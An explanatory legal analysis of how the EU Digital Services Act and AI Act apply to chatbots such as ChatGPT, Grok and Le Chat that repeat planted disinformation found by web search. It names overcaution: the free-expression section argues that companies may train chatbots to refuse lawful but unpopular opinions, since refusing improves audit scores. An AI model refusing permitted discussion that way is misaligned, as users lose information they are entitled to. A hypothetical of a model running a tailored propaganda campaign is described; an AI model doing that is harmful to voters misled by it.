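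The article also cites the harm chatbots do to news publishers, whose sites lose visitors when people read a summary instead, as evidence for how to interpret the law. This part of the argument is weaker because a search engine qualifies for designation based on its number of users, and its risks are assessed afterwards. Harm to publishers is a good reason to want the duties to apply, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is a search engine.

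In the same month, Lorente and Gardhouse argued that the Commission should treat ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform. OpenAI would then have to assess the risks of both functions, including those from custom GPTs. Under a designation as a search engine alone, it is unclear how the Act applies to a custom GPT built to spread propaganda.

In *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025), Joan Barata, a visiting professor at Católica University in Porto, doubted that the Act covered ChatGPT because the service did not seem to fit any of the three kinds of intermediary. Barata thought that only some of its features were strictly search, and that regulators would need to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers, even if those answers start from a search.

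After the decision, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University developed this doubt in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published by Il Sole 24 Ore. Intermediaries carry no editorial responsibility because they are supposed to be essentially neutral towards the content they handle. Search engines mostly point to what other people wrote, whereas a generative AI system seems to create most of its output. Bassini accepts that "any format" could cover a summary of other people's pages, but finds compiling such content hard to distinguish from editing it.

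The best objection to the designation is that a service that writes its own text is not an intermediary. But Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries above their links. By the same reasoning, Google Search would gradually leave the DSA as its summaries replaced its links, and legislators can hardly have wanted that. The objection is much stronger for answers that involve no search, because those answers have no identifiable third-party content behind them.

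The other available label, very large online platform, also had a drawback. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this label would have implied that a model's output is other people's material, the premise of the liability exemption for hosts.

### The designation of 31 August 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that the Commission aimed to finish its assessment in the first quarter of the year. In late April, OpenAI reported a higher figure of about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search for the six months to March, and the Commission was still assessing the classification (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The decision came on 31 August.

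In two sentences of its press release, the European Commission reasons that ChatGPT is an AI system that can respond to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine under the DSA". The Commission uses "hybrid" to mean a service that both converses and searches, unlike Lorente and Gardhouse, who use the word differently. It designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, not as a platform.

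The user threshold was never in dispute, since the April figure was three and a half times the required 45 million. OpenAI has since reported about 185.6 million users for the six months to 30 September 2026, 54% more than a year earlier. These numbers cover only the search feature. An active user of a search engine must submit a query and see the results, so someone who only asks ChatGPT to polish a cover letter shouldn't be in the total.

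ChatGPT was already subject to the DSA's general duties, and the Commission and OpenAI had treated it as a search engine for that purpose since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027 by the Commission's count, to meet the stricter duties. Until then, the decision does not change OpenAI's duties regarding an answer about Merz's plane.

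### Answers without a web search

ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of prompts, according to a 2025 estimate cited by Lorente and Gardhouse, and whether it searches is usually determined automatically. MLex reported that members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps in regulation. The press release doesn't settle this, and the Commission had not published the full decision when Stan wrote about it in early September.

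Stan illustrates the difference with an election. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local vote, the DSA should now apply. If the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for and the chatbot introduces a false claim, the DSA may not apply.

Case A shows how awkward this boundary is. A reader asks whether Merz bought the plane, and ChatGPT searches, finds the EUInfo article and confirms the story. On any reading of the decision, that answer comes from a search engine. The reader then asks what the purchase reveals about how Merz treats public money. ChatGPT replies without a new search, but its reply depends entirely on the page it retrieved earlier. A week later the reader starts a new chat and asks whether Merz is corrupt, and the model answers from its training alone. A lawyer could place only the first answer within the search engine, although the reader has no reason to think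 the three answers come from different services.

The boldest of the three arguments for covering all of them is that answering from training is itself a kind of search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which models look up facts in their own parameters in a way that resembles retrieval from an index, and they would count every ChatGPT user towards the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the text of the Digital Services Act. A model answering from training isn't performing searches of websites, whereas the chatbot described in recital 119 of the AI Act is. Article 3(q) of the Digital Services Act, which defines a search engine's active users, also refers to indexed information. Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge the difficulty with indexing, but reply that a rigid reading would put form over substance.

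Another argument is that the Commission designated ChatGPT, not ChatGPT search. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions, and that this matches earlier practice. The Commission designated Snapchat, for example, for its social networking component and not for its messaging service. That example supports both sides, because it shows that a designation can name a whole app even when only part of the app is the reason for it.

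The third argument seems the strongest because it doesn't require treating a conversation as a search. Article 34(1) obliges a designated service to assess risks that stem from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems", and from the way people use it. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is such a related system. The press release uses similar language when it describes the Commission's powers to examine the functions behind a designated service and "any related system". On this view, OpenAI would have to assess the chat function because it is related to the search engine, even if the chat function had no designation of its own.

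The EU's General Court has already ruled on a mixed service. Zalando, a German fashion retailer that sells its own stock and lets other sellers use its site, was among the companies that challenged their designations, as Pinsent Masons mention. In September 2025 the court held that Zalando was an online platform only to the extent that other sellers used it. It still upheld the designation and let the Commission count all of the site's more than 83 million users, because Zalando could not show which of them had seen other sellers' offers. By analogy, the Commission can designate a service because of one of its parts, which supports designating ChatGPT. But the ruling also suggests that the other parts keep their own legal classification, so OpenAI could cite it in favour of a narrow reading. There is no public sign that OpenAI has challenged its designation.

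The narrow reading would still cover much of the model's behaviour. The same model decides whether to search, chooses among the pages it finds and writes the answer, so OpenAI can't properly assess its search feature without assessing how the model behaves. Vermeulen and Lemoine similarly argue that a model's design, from its training data to the ranking of its output, affects the information users receive. Retrieval is also the main way that recent planted stories, like the one about Merz, reach a chatbot's answers. The narrow reading would leave out claims that a model learned in training and repeats without searching, and long conversations in which a chatbot might gradually persuade someone.

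Bassini expects that the Commission will have to clarify whether it will apply the Act to the search features or to the whole service. It may have to do so soon after January 2027, when it can examine which parts of the service OpenAI has covered in its risk assessment.

### AI features inside designated services

An AI feature can also come under the strictest duties without being designated itself. The Commission told Jahangir in October 2025 that a large language model could fall within the DSA if a company integrated it into a designated service. The company's risk assessment must cover the design of the whole service, including new features.

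Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are the clearest example because they are part of Google Search, which has been a designated service since 2023. The same applies to Microsoft's Copilot answers within Bing, which is also a designated search engine. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated systems, is using the DSA's data-access rules to examine whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by diverting readers from news sites.

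Legal coverage alone has not made these features reliable. The AI search summaries that did worst in NPR's test are a type of feature that already falls under the strictest rules in the EU.

Grok, which resembles case D, comes under the Act through X, the platform it is built into. Stieffatre, in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, quotes a Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source added that the conclusion "would have been different" for a chatbot integrated into a social network, as Grok is. X therefore has to consider how Grok might spread a story like the one about Merz, along with the risks from users' posts and its recommendation algorithm. If a user posts Grok's answer, it also becomes platform content like any other post.

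This route depends on where people use the assistant. Grok has its own website and app, where questions don't go through X. Similarly, Google's models write the AI Overviews and also run the separate Gemini app. A company could therefore face the strictest duties for an answer in one product and only the general ones for the same answer in another.

### Chatbots without a designation

As far as public announcements show, ChatGPT was still the only chatbot with its own designation in December 2026. Other chatbots may also be large enough to be designated.

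| Service | Source of the strictest DSA duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Its own designation as a search engine | Duties apply by January 2027 |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | Google Search's designation | Duties apply |
| Copilot answers in Bing | Bing's designation | Duties apply |
| Grok within X | X's designation | Duties apply |
| Gemini app | None | No designation announced |
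| Copilot and Grok as separate apps | None | No designation announced |
| Claude, Le Chat, Perplexity, DeepSeek | None | No designation announced |

The Gemini app is the most likely next candidate. It passed one billion monthly users worldwide in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). It would reach the threshold of 45 million EU users if 4.5% of them were in the EU, which has more than 5% of the world's population. This is only a rough guide, because the threshold concerns EU users of the search function, and usage varies a lot between countries.

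The Commission's reasoning should extend to the other chatbots in the table. They can all search the web and write an answer from the results, so they look like online search engines too. The DSA's general duties apply to search engines of any size. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises companies with large EU audiences to assume they will eventually be designated. Its reading of the test is fair, though the law firm sells advice on the subject and so has some interest in making it seem urgent.

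Whether the Commission designates a large chatbot depends partly on how the provider interprets the law. Search engines must publish their EU user numbers at least every six months, and OpenAI, Reddit and Roblox all declared the figures that led to their designations. A company that doesn't regard its chatbot as a search engine has no reason to publish any. Article 33 of the Act allows the Commission to rely on information from other sources, so it can still designate a provider that publishes no figures, though more slowly.

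Smaller products more clearly fall outside the strictest duties. The publisher's chatbot in case B might count as a search engine because the publisher left open-web search switched on. If it searched only the newspaper's own archive, it would not count, because an archive isn't "in principle, all websites". Either way, its audience is far below the 45 million threshold for the strictest duties. The small firm's assistant in case C performs no searches, so the DSA could at most treat it as a host of its users' stored chats.

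Buying a model from OpenAI wouldn't change the publisher's position, because the Commission designated the ChatGPT service and not the models behind it.

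## What must a designated service do about disinformation that is lawful?

A designated service must assess how it helps lawful disinformation spread, take reasonable steps to limit the harm, and let auditors, officials and researchers check the result. It does not have to delete lawful content. These duties will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Legislators wrote them mainly with social networks in mind, so most of the detail that could help a chatbot company comes from non-binding guidelines and a voluntary code.

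### Assessing the risk

Under Article 34, in the text that the Council of the EU (2022) published, every risk assessment has to cover four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects on public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, and in relation to gender-based violence

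The story about Merz's plane concerns civic discourse and elections. A planted story about a vaccine would also concern public health.

Articles 34 and 35 of the *Digital Services Act* do not contain the word "disinformation". The link comes from recital 84, under which providers should also consider legal information that contributes to one of the listed risks, and pay particular attention to how people use their services to "disseminate or amplify misleading or deceptive content, including disinformation". False content is therefore a risk only through its effect on something the Act protects, such as an election, and the service's part in producing that effect.

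Under Recital 79, providers should weigh a risk by how likely it is, how many people it could affect, and how hard the damage would be to undo. A wrong answer about Merz given to one reader is not a systemic risk, but a weakness that lets any day-old website determine what ChatGPT tells people could be one, especially in the last days before a vote, when there is no time for a correction.

The assessment must also analyse how "intentional manipulation" affects each risk. The Act's examples are fake accounts, bots and other inauthentic or automated use, which are problems inside a social network. The people behind EUInfo did not need a ChatGPT account, because they only had to publish a page that its search would find. This can still count as manipulating the service, since the Act's examples are not a complete list and publishing pages to influence a search engine's results is an old way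 of manipulating it, although a narrow reader could say that they manipulated only the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine similarly argue that recital 84's concern with algorithmic amplification applies directly to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

The assessment must also cover the rapid spread of illegal content and of information that breaks the service's terms and conditions. A company that drops a rule against misinformation therefore has less to examine on this point, though under recital 84 it should still consider misleading content.

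Providers must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before they deploy any functionality likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The second requirement is awkward for AI companies because, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out, generative AI changes quickly through model updates and new features, and providers have little guidance. The Act doesn't specify whether a new model behind an unchanged chat window is a new "functionality". A new model should count if it chooses sources differently, because that could change every user's answers at once.

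### Reducing the risk

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and gives eleven examples. Those most relevant to a chatbot are changing the design or interface, testing and adapting algorithms, improving risk detection, giving users more information, and working with other companies through codes of conduct. Recital 88 adds that a provider could make authoritative sources more visible. The provider chooses among these measures but must give particular consideration to their effect on fundamental rights.

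The Article mentions removing content only in connection with notices about illegal content. A chatbot company also needs removal less than a social network does, because it controls the wording of its answers. ChatGPT could decline to confirm the plane story, or add that only one new website reports it, and the EUInfo article would stay online.

Article 36 gives the Commission stronger powers in a crisis, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A wave of planted reports during an armed attack on a member state might meet this threshold, but a fabricated story about a plane purchase would fall far short of it. On the recommendation of the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, the Commission can order a provider to assess how its service contributes to the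 threat and take measures to limit that contribution. The order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. The provider still chooses the measures, although the Commission can require it to reconsider them.

### Audits, researchers and published reports

A designated service must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance once a year. Article 37 bars auditors whose fee depends on the result, and those who have recently sold the company other services on the same matters. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has one month to adopt the recommendations or explain in writing why it won't.

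Under Article 40, regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance and ask the company to explain how its algorithms work. Independent researchers can apply for access through a national regulator, which for OpenAI is the Irish one because its EU company is in Ireland. OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

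This may be the most useful of the new duties for disinformation. Researchers could ask how often ChatGPT's search finds only one source for a claim, or how often its answers cite sites from the Pravda network. That would help fill the largest gap in the existing audits. Researchers have a separate right to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, but this helps much more with a social network, where posts are public, than with a chatbot, where nearly all conversations are private.

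ChatGPT now carries advertisements in 31 European countries, according to Slaughter and May, so OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable archive of them under Article 39 that shows who paid for each one. An influence operation that bought advertisements would leave a record there, though possibly under a false name.

Article 42 requires the company to publish its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and the audit report, though it may remove confidential information. Regulators receive each assessment when the company finishes it, but the company has three months after receiving the audit report to publish the documents. The first designated services had to comply from August 2023 and published their first assessments in November 2024, about 15 months later. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would appear around April 2028.

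### The 2024 election guidelines

Article 35 allows the Commission to issue guidelines on particular risks, and in March 2024 it issued guidelines on elections. They aren't binding, but a provider that departs from them should be able to show that its own measures work equally well. The Commission recommends having election measures in place between one and six months before a vote and keeping them for at least a month afterwards.

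Part of the guidelines deals with generative AI. Providers whose services can create misleading content should, among other things:

- make AI-generated content detectable, for example with watermarks
- base election information on reliable sources where possible, such as the electoral authorities
- make sure that the answer represents any source it cites accurately
- warn users about possible errors and point them to authoritative sources
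- test the system before release by trying to make it fail on election topics, a practice known as red-teaming
- set and track measures of how accurately it answers election questions

These measures work better against a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date than against one that repeats a planted story. When Le Chat confirmed the plane purchase and cited EUInfo, it accurately reported what the article claimed. The answer would fail only the test of reliable sources, and only if the provider treated gossip about a chancellor's spending as election information. Electoral authorities do not publish information that would refute such a claim.

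### The Disinformation Code

The Disinformation Code is broader, with 43 commitments and 128 specific measures on subjects from advertising to fact-checking, and it applies all year round. According to *The Code* (Code of Conduct on Disinformation), signatories use "disinformation" to include misinformation, influence operations and foreign interference, which avoids the problem of proving intent. They sign up only to the commitments they consider relevant to their services and can leave by notifying a task force.

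Since the Code became part of the DSA framework on 1 July 2025, auditors have had to check whether designated services keep the commitments they signed. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) calls the Code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for compliance. In March 2026, signatories including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok published their first reports since the change. The reports cover the second half of 2025 and include chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections.

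The Code contains little specific guidance on chatbots. Its text has barely changed since June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Commitment 15 applies to companies that run AI systems and spread AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, through their services. They promise to "take into consideration" the AI Act's transparency duties and its list of banned manipulative practices. The commitment does not cover an AI system that mistakenly repeats a false claim it found on the web.

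Commitment 16 is more useful because signatories share information about influence operations that move between services, including how known actors shift to less supervised platforms. The Merz story spread this way, from a website to X and then into a chatbot. A warning from one company could have prompted the others to check the site.

The companies that most needed that warning have not joined. In late November 2026, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Signatories* listed Google, Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn and TikTok, but not X, OpenAI or any other company whose main product is a chatbot. Google had signed for Search, YouTube and its advertising business, but not for the separate Gemini app. Several organisations that have tested chatbots for propaganda are members, including NewsGuard, GDI and Reporters Without Borders, so they share a forum with Google and Microsoft but not with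 OpenAI.

OpenAI can join the Code at any time. Membership would help it argue that it had taken reasonable measures under Article 35, but would give its auditor more commitments to check. The Code is voluntary, but if a company declines an invitation to take part without properly explaining why, the Commission may take that into account under recital 104 of the DSA.

### The European Democracy Shield

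In November 2025 the Commission announced the European Democracy Shield to counter foreign interference and disinformation. It creates no new duties for chatbots. Jahangir's *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement* (2025) describes the Shield as relying more on coordination and voluntary measures than on enforcing existing digital rules.

The most important measure for designated services is a DSA incidents and crisis protocol, which the Commission and the Board are to prepare for large, cross-border information operations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It would help EU and national authorities respond together. The protocol could be valuable because a story like the one about Merz's plane can reach a chatbot within weeks, while risk assessments are annual. The European Commission lists the protocol as still in preparation.

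Other parts of the Shield are further along. The European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which is meant to help governments and EU bodies share warnings, began work in February 2026. By September it was developing an election handbook and a blueprint for countering foreign information manipulation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy* (2026). Researchers, fact-checkers and media organisations can apply to join its stakeholder platform until 17 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience*.

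In June 2026 a special committee of the European Parliament adopted proposals for binding tools, stronger sanctions and greater accountability for platforms (European Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield*). Until the Commission proposes legislation along these lines and the Parliament and Council adopt it, OpenAI's obligations come from the DSA itself.

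### A worked example: planted stories in ChatGPT

Suppose OpenAI is writing the section of its first assessment on planted content. France elects a president in spring 2027, only a few months after the duties begin, so that election is an obvious test case. *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, a method from the civil-liberties network Liberties, separates lasting risks to public debate from election risks, which analysts identify by following what people are currently discussing. Under this method, OpenAI would need a general assessment and a list of French stories that it updates during the campaign.

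The table shows what such an assessment could examine. The measures are illustrations, and Article 35 would allow others.

| Subject | What OpenAI could examine | A measure it could choose | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source ranking | How often answers rely on new sites, copied bylines or known propaganda networks | Give less weight to a new site that nobody else confirms | Whether answers improve, not only whether the sites disappear from the citations |
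| Data voids | How often a search finds only one independent source | Tell the reader that only one source reports the claim | Invented claims that OpenAI has not seen before |
| Languages | Whether error rates differ between EU languages | Search in several languages before answering | The same claims in each official language |
| Election periods | Whether false claims about candidates increase before a vote | Daily checks on new stories, with staff who know the country | Records of how quickly staff acted on each story |

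The auditor emphasizes answers because, in GDI's experiment, Claude agreed with the false claim about as often with a blocklist as without one. A company could truthfully report that it had blocked every known Pravda domain even if its model's answers had barely changed.

Sample size also matters. The invented chatbot from the discussion of audits stated planted claims as true in 25% of its answers on data voids. Suppose OpenAI reports that a new warning has cut this rate to 10%. An auditor who asks 20 questions and gets two bad answers also measures 10%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 30%, which includes the original 25%, so the warning may have done nothing. With 20 bad answers to 200 questions, the interval is about 7% to 15%, which is good evidence of an improvement. Repeating the test in all 24 official EU languages would take 4,800 questions, fewer than Greene and Shapiro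 put to each model.

The auditor should also test whether the measure harms accurate reporting. When a local newspaper breaks a true story, it is the only source for a while, just as EUInfo was for the plane. If the new warning appeared on 90% of planted stories and 60% of true exclusives, readers would learn to distrust small newsrooms almost as much as fake ones. Media pluralism is one of the rights in Article 34, so the assessment should include this harm. A better rule might also consider the site's age and whether its authors exist, since a newspaper with a long archive would pass both checks.

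Before the US midterms in November 2026, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works for information on registration, deadlines and polling places (OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*). Democracy Works compiles voting information with state and local election officials. An equivalent for France would meet much of what the 2024 guidelines recommend, but voters couldn't use it to check whether a story about a candidate is true.

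### What published assessments reveal

Google, Microsoft and X have been through this process several times. In March 2024 the Commission formally asked Google Search, Bing, X and five other services how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including false answers, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Two months later it ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents and data about Bing's AI features that were missing from its earlier reply. In January 2026 it opened proceedings against X over Grok, mainly because of sexualised images. One issue was whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the platform. These steps suggest that the companies' own assessments of generative AI had not satisfied the Commission.

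The companies accept that disinformation belongs in the assessments. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network points out in *Platforms recognize that disinformation is a big systemic risk* that platforms described it as a systemic risk in their own submissions while retreating from earlier work against it. Fact-checkers have an interest here, because some platforms pay for their work, but the contrast is fair.

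The published reports mostly lack evidence that mitigation measures work. Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) found very little data on the effectiveness of mitigation in the first round. They thought the absence of a fixed format might have helped to uncover unexpected risks at first, but that the Commission now knew enough to set one. *From First to Second Iteration*, their later comparison of two rounds, again looks at whether outsiders can assess the effect of each measure, and at whether companies treat risks as a product of their own design or only of misuse by others. That distinction matters for chatbots because a company that blames misuse will describe the Pravda network at length, while one that examines its own design will ask why its search relied on a site that was one day old.

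The European Board for Digital Services' annual reports on systemic risks could make up for some of this. According to EFCSN, the first mostly summarized the companies' self-assessments, with additions from researchers and civil society. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a 2026 critique of that report, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' claims critically and draw on independent research. The Board's *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives particular attention to protecting minors. Chatbots have no established set of measures to compare, so a critical report on the AI features of Google Search, Bing and X would be especially useful to OpenAI and its auditor.

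### The free-expression objection

Critics fear that these duties will lead companies to suppress lawful speech. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, raises this concern in *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning for Freedom of Expression*. Part of the concern is that no article defines a "negative effect on civic discourse", and reasonable people disagree about whether a harsh or one-sided argument damages public debate or is simply part of it. A company that does too little risks a fine, while one that is too cautious mostly risks complaints, so companies have an incentive to be overly cautious. And since the company carries out the assessment, a private firm decides which lawful claims are harmful.

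*Disinformation Dilemma*, a study of political satire under the DSA, accepts that people can use satire as cover for malicious content, but warns of excessive moderation and a chilling effect. A chatbot that has learned to avoid false statements about politicians may refuse to write a sketch about Merz hiding from nuclear war in a Boeing 747.

*The perils of legally defining disinformation* (2021) explains that some member states have made forms of disinformation illegal. The DSA's procedures for illegal content then apply to those falsehoods. A government that defined disinformation broadly could therefore demand the removal of content that services would otherwise only have to manage as a risk.

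The Act's defenders have a good argument from its text. The duties concern the design of the service, and no provision requires a company to delete lawful content. Article 34 also treats negative effects on freedom of expression as a systemic risk, so a company that suppresses too much must report and reduce that risk. Recital 90 adds that freedom of expression deserves special consideration in judging whether a measure is reasonable.

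The objection is weaker for chatbots in one respect. A social network that deletes a post takes away someone's chance to speak, but if ChatGPT declines to repeat EUInfo's claim, EUInfo can still publish it and users can still read it there. OpenAI also decides what its chatbot presents as true whether or not the DSA applies, because a chatbot cannot answer a factual question without taking some position. The DSA requires OpenAI to explain how it makes these decisions and lets outsiders check.

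The text does not remove the incentive to be cautious, however, and a chatbot's caution can be hard to notice. Users can complain when a platform removes their post, but they may never know that a chatbot's bland or evasive answer could have been different. Refusing is also the easiest way to improve an audit score.

A chatbot does more harm by refusing to discuss an opinion than by refusing to confirm a false claim, such as a purchase that never happened. Many Europeans sincerely believe that sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia, but this is also a Kremlin talking point, and a company that wants an easy audit may train its chatbot to avoid it. An auditor could check for this by asking the chatbot to make the best case for lawful but unpopular views, and counting refusals as failures alongside false answers.

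## Does repeated disinformation count as a systemic risk under the AI Act?

A model that only repeats a planted story it found on the web probably doesn't pose a systemic risk under the AI Act. The Act shares the term "systemic risk" with the DSA but ties it to capabilities that only the most advanced models have, and much weaker models also repeat falsehoods. A model that writes persuasive propaganda tailored to thousands of readers is more likely to pose such a risk. The answer matters most for chatbots without a DSA designation, such as Le Chat, because the DSA doesn't require their providers to assess the risk.

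### What every model provider owes

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts providers of general-purpose models in two tiers, and the lower one covers all of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count even if it exceeds that threshold.

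Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation that the authorities can ask to see, and to give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

None of these duties concerns whether the model's answers are true. The training summary is the most useful against disinformation, because providers must use the Commission's template to list the web domains they scraped most heavily, and researchers could look for Pravda sites among them. But the summary covers only training data, and Le Chat found the EUInfo article through a web search.

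Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open licence, earn no money from it, and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. So in case C, the developer of the open-weight model may not have to give the small firm anything beyond what it has already published.

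### The upper tier

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks and theft

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A false answer about Merz's plane would rarely qualify as one, so the second duty is the one that matters for disinformation.

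A model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. That number was still in *Article 51* in July 2026, although the Commission can change it.

A common estimate of a language model's training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens. The version with 8 billion parameters therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. The version with 405 billion parameters took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The calculation does not measure how either model treats a doubtful source.

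A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing. Teaching a model to refuse requests for propaganda would therefore not take it out of the upper tier, though it could count as mitigation.

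The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Providers of upper-tier models have extra duties, and a separate definition determines which risks they must assess.

### Three conditions for a systemic risk

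Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find three elements in Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on the model and on each other's products.

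"Specific" is the most disputed word, and the paper sets out three ways to read it. If it refers to a category of risk, such as disinformation, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can produce disinformation too. If it refers to the level of risk, a risk qualifies when the most advanced models significantly increase it. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so this reading requires comparing the most advanced models with older ones. On the loosest reading, the risk need only come from an ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, whether or not other models share it.

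Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that comparing risk levels fits the Act best. The loosest reading makes little sense given Article 51, which identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and training compute. If the ability to write text were enough, almost every language model would have high-impact capabilities.

The market condition could also be read narrowly or broadly. The AI Act is a market law, so a company could argue that only economic damage counts, and a false story about a chancellor causes little of it. Hacker and colleagues prefer to see the EU market as partly defined by fundamental rights, so that harm to those rights is also harm to the market. They admit that the wording isn't conclusive. The dispute may not matter much for the most popular models, since their reach alone can count as market impact.

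### A repeated story and a tailored campaign

Two examples help show how the definition applies. In the first, a model answers a question about Merz's plane by repeating the EUInfo article that its search returned. In the second, the people behind the story use a model to write the claim in thousands of versions, including one for a pensioner worried about heating bills and another for a soldier's family, and to answer replies in the same way.

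| Condition | Repeats a story it retrieved | Writes personalised propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Doubtful, because weaker models do it too | Plausible, if better models persuade more people or run campaigns with less help |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Possible for a widely used model, through many false answers | Possible, especially before an election |
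| Able to spread across the value chain | Partly, because products inherit the model's judgement but not its search | Yes, because any product built on the model could offer the ability |

The first condition is the hardest for the repeated story to meet. A small open-weight model connected to a search engine can summarise EUInfo, and a better model may be less likely to repeat its claims. Hacker and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-3.5 gave fabricated answers 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. Those tests measured fabrication, though, which is a different error from relying on an unreliable page. None of the audits discussed earlier set out to test whether more capable models are less likely to repeat claims from planted pages.

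Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 1,000 people ask each of two chatbots about the plane. The older model falsely confirms the story to 300 of them and the frontier model to 200. If 40% of those 300 believe the older model, 120 people are misled. The frontier model does more harm only if over 60% of its 200 believe it, and the law would require a significant difference. Better writing and more convincing citations might push belief that high, but someone would have to measure it.

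The third condition is easier to meet, because if a model tends to trust a lone source, every product built on it may inherit the weakness, including the publisher's chatbot in case B. The search index and any list of blocked sites usually belong to the product, so only some products will repeat the plane story.

The tailored campaign fits the definition better. It still would not qualify if "specific" refers to a whole category of risk, because older models can also write propaganda. If the test instead compares levels of risk, the outcome depends on whether frontier models are significantly more persuasive or can do more of the work unaided. A model that registers the sites, writes and posts the articles, and adjusts its message to the replies replaces a team of people, unlike an older model that only drafts text. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the strategic distortion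 of people's behaviour or beliefs as an example of what the most advanced models could enable. Harmful manipulation is also on the GPAI Code's list of risks.

### The argument that repetition counts

Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives the best support for counting repeated disinformation as a systemic risk. It lists "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" and negative effects on democratic processes among systemic risks, and also mentions "the facilitation of disinformation". An answer that confirms the plane story disseminates false content in the ordinary sense of the words, whatever the model's maker intended.

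The recital also says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that its reliability and access to tools influence them. Web search is a tool, and trusting a site that is one day old is a failure of reliability. On this view, comparing one answer from a frontier model with one from an old model leaves out reach. A frontier model may answer for tens of millions of people, so the same weakness does far more damage.

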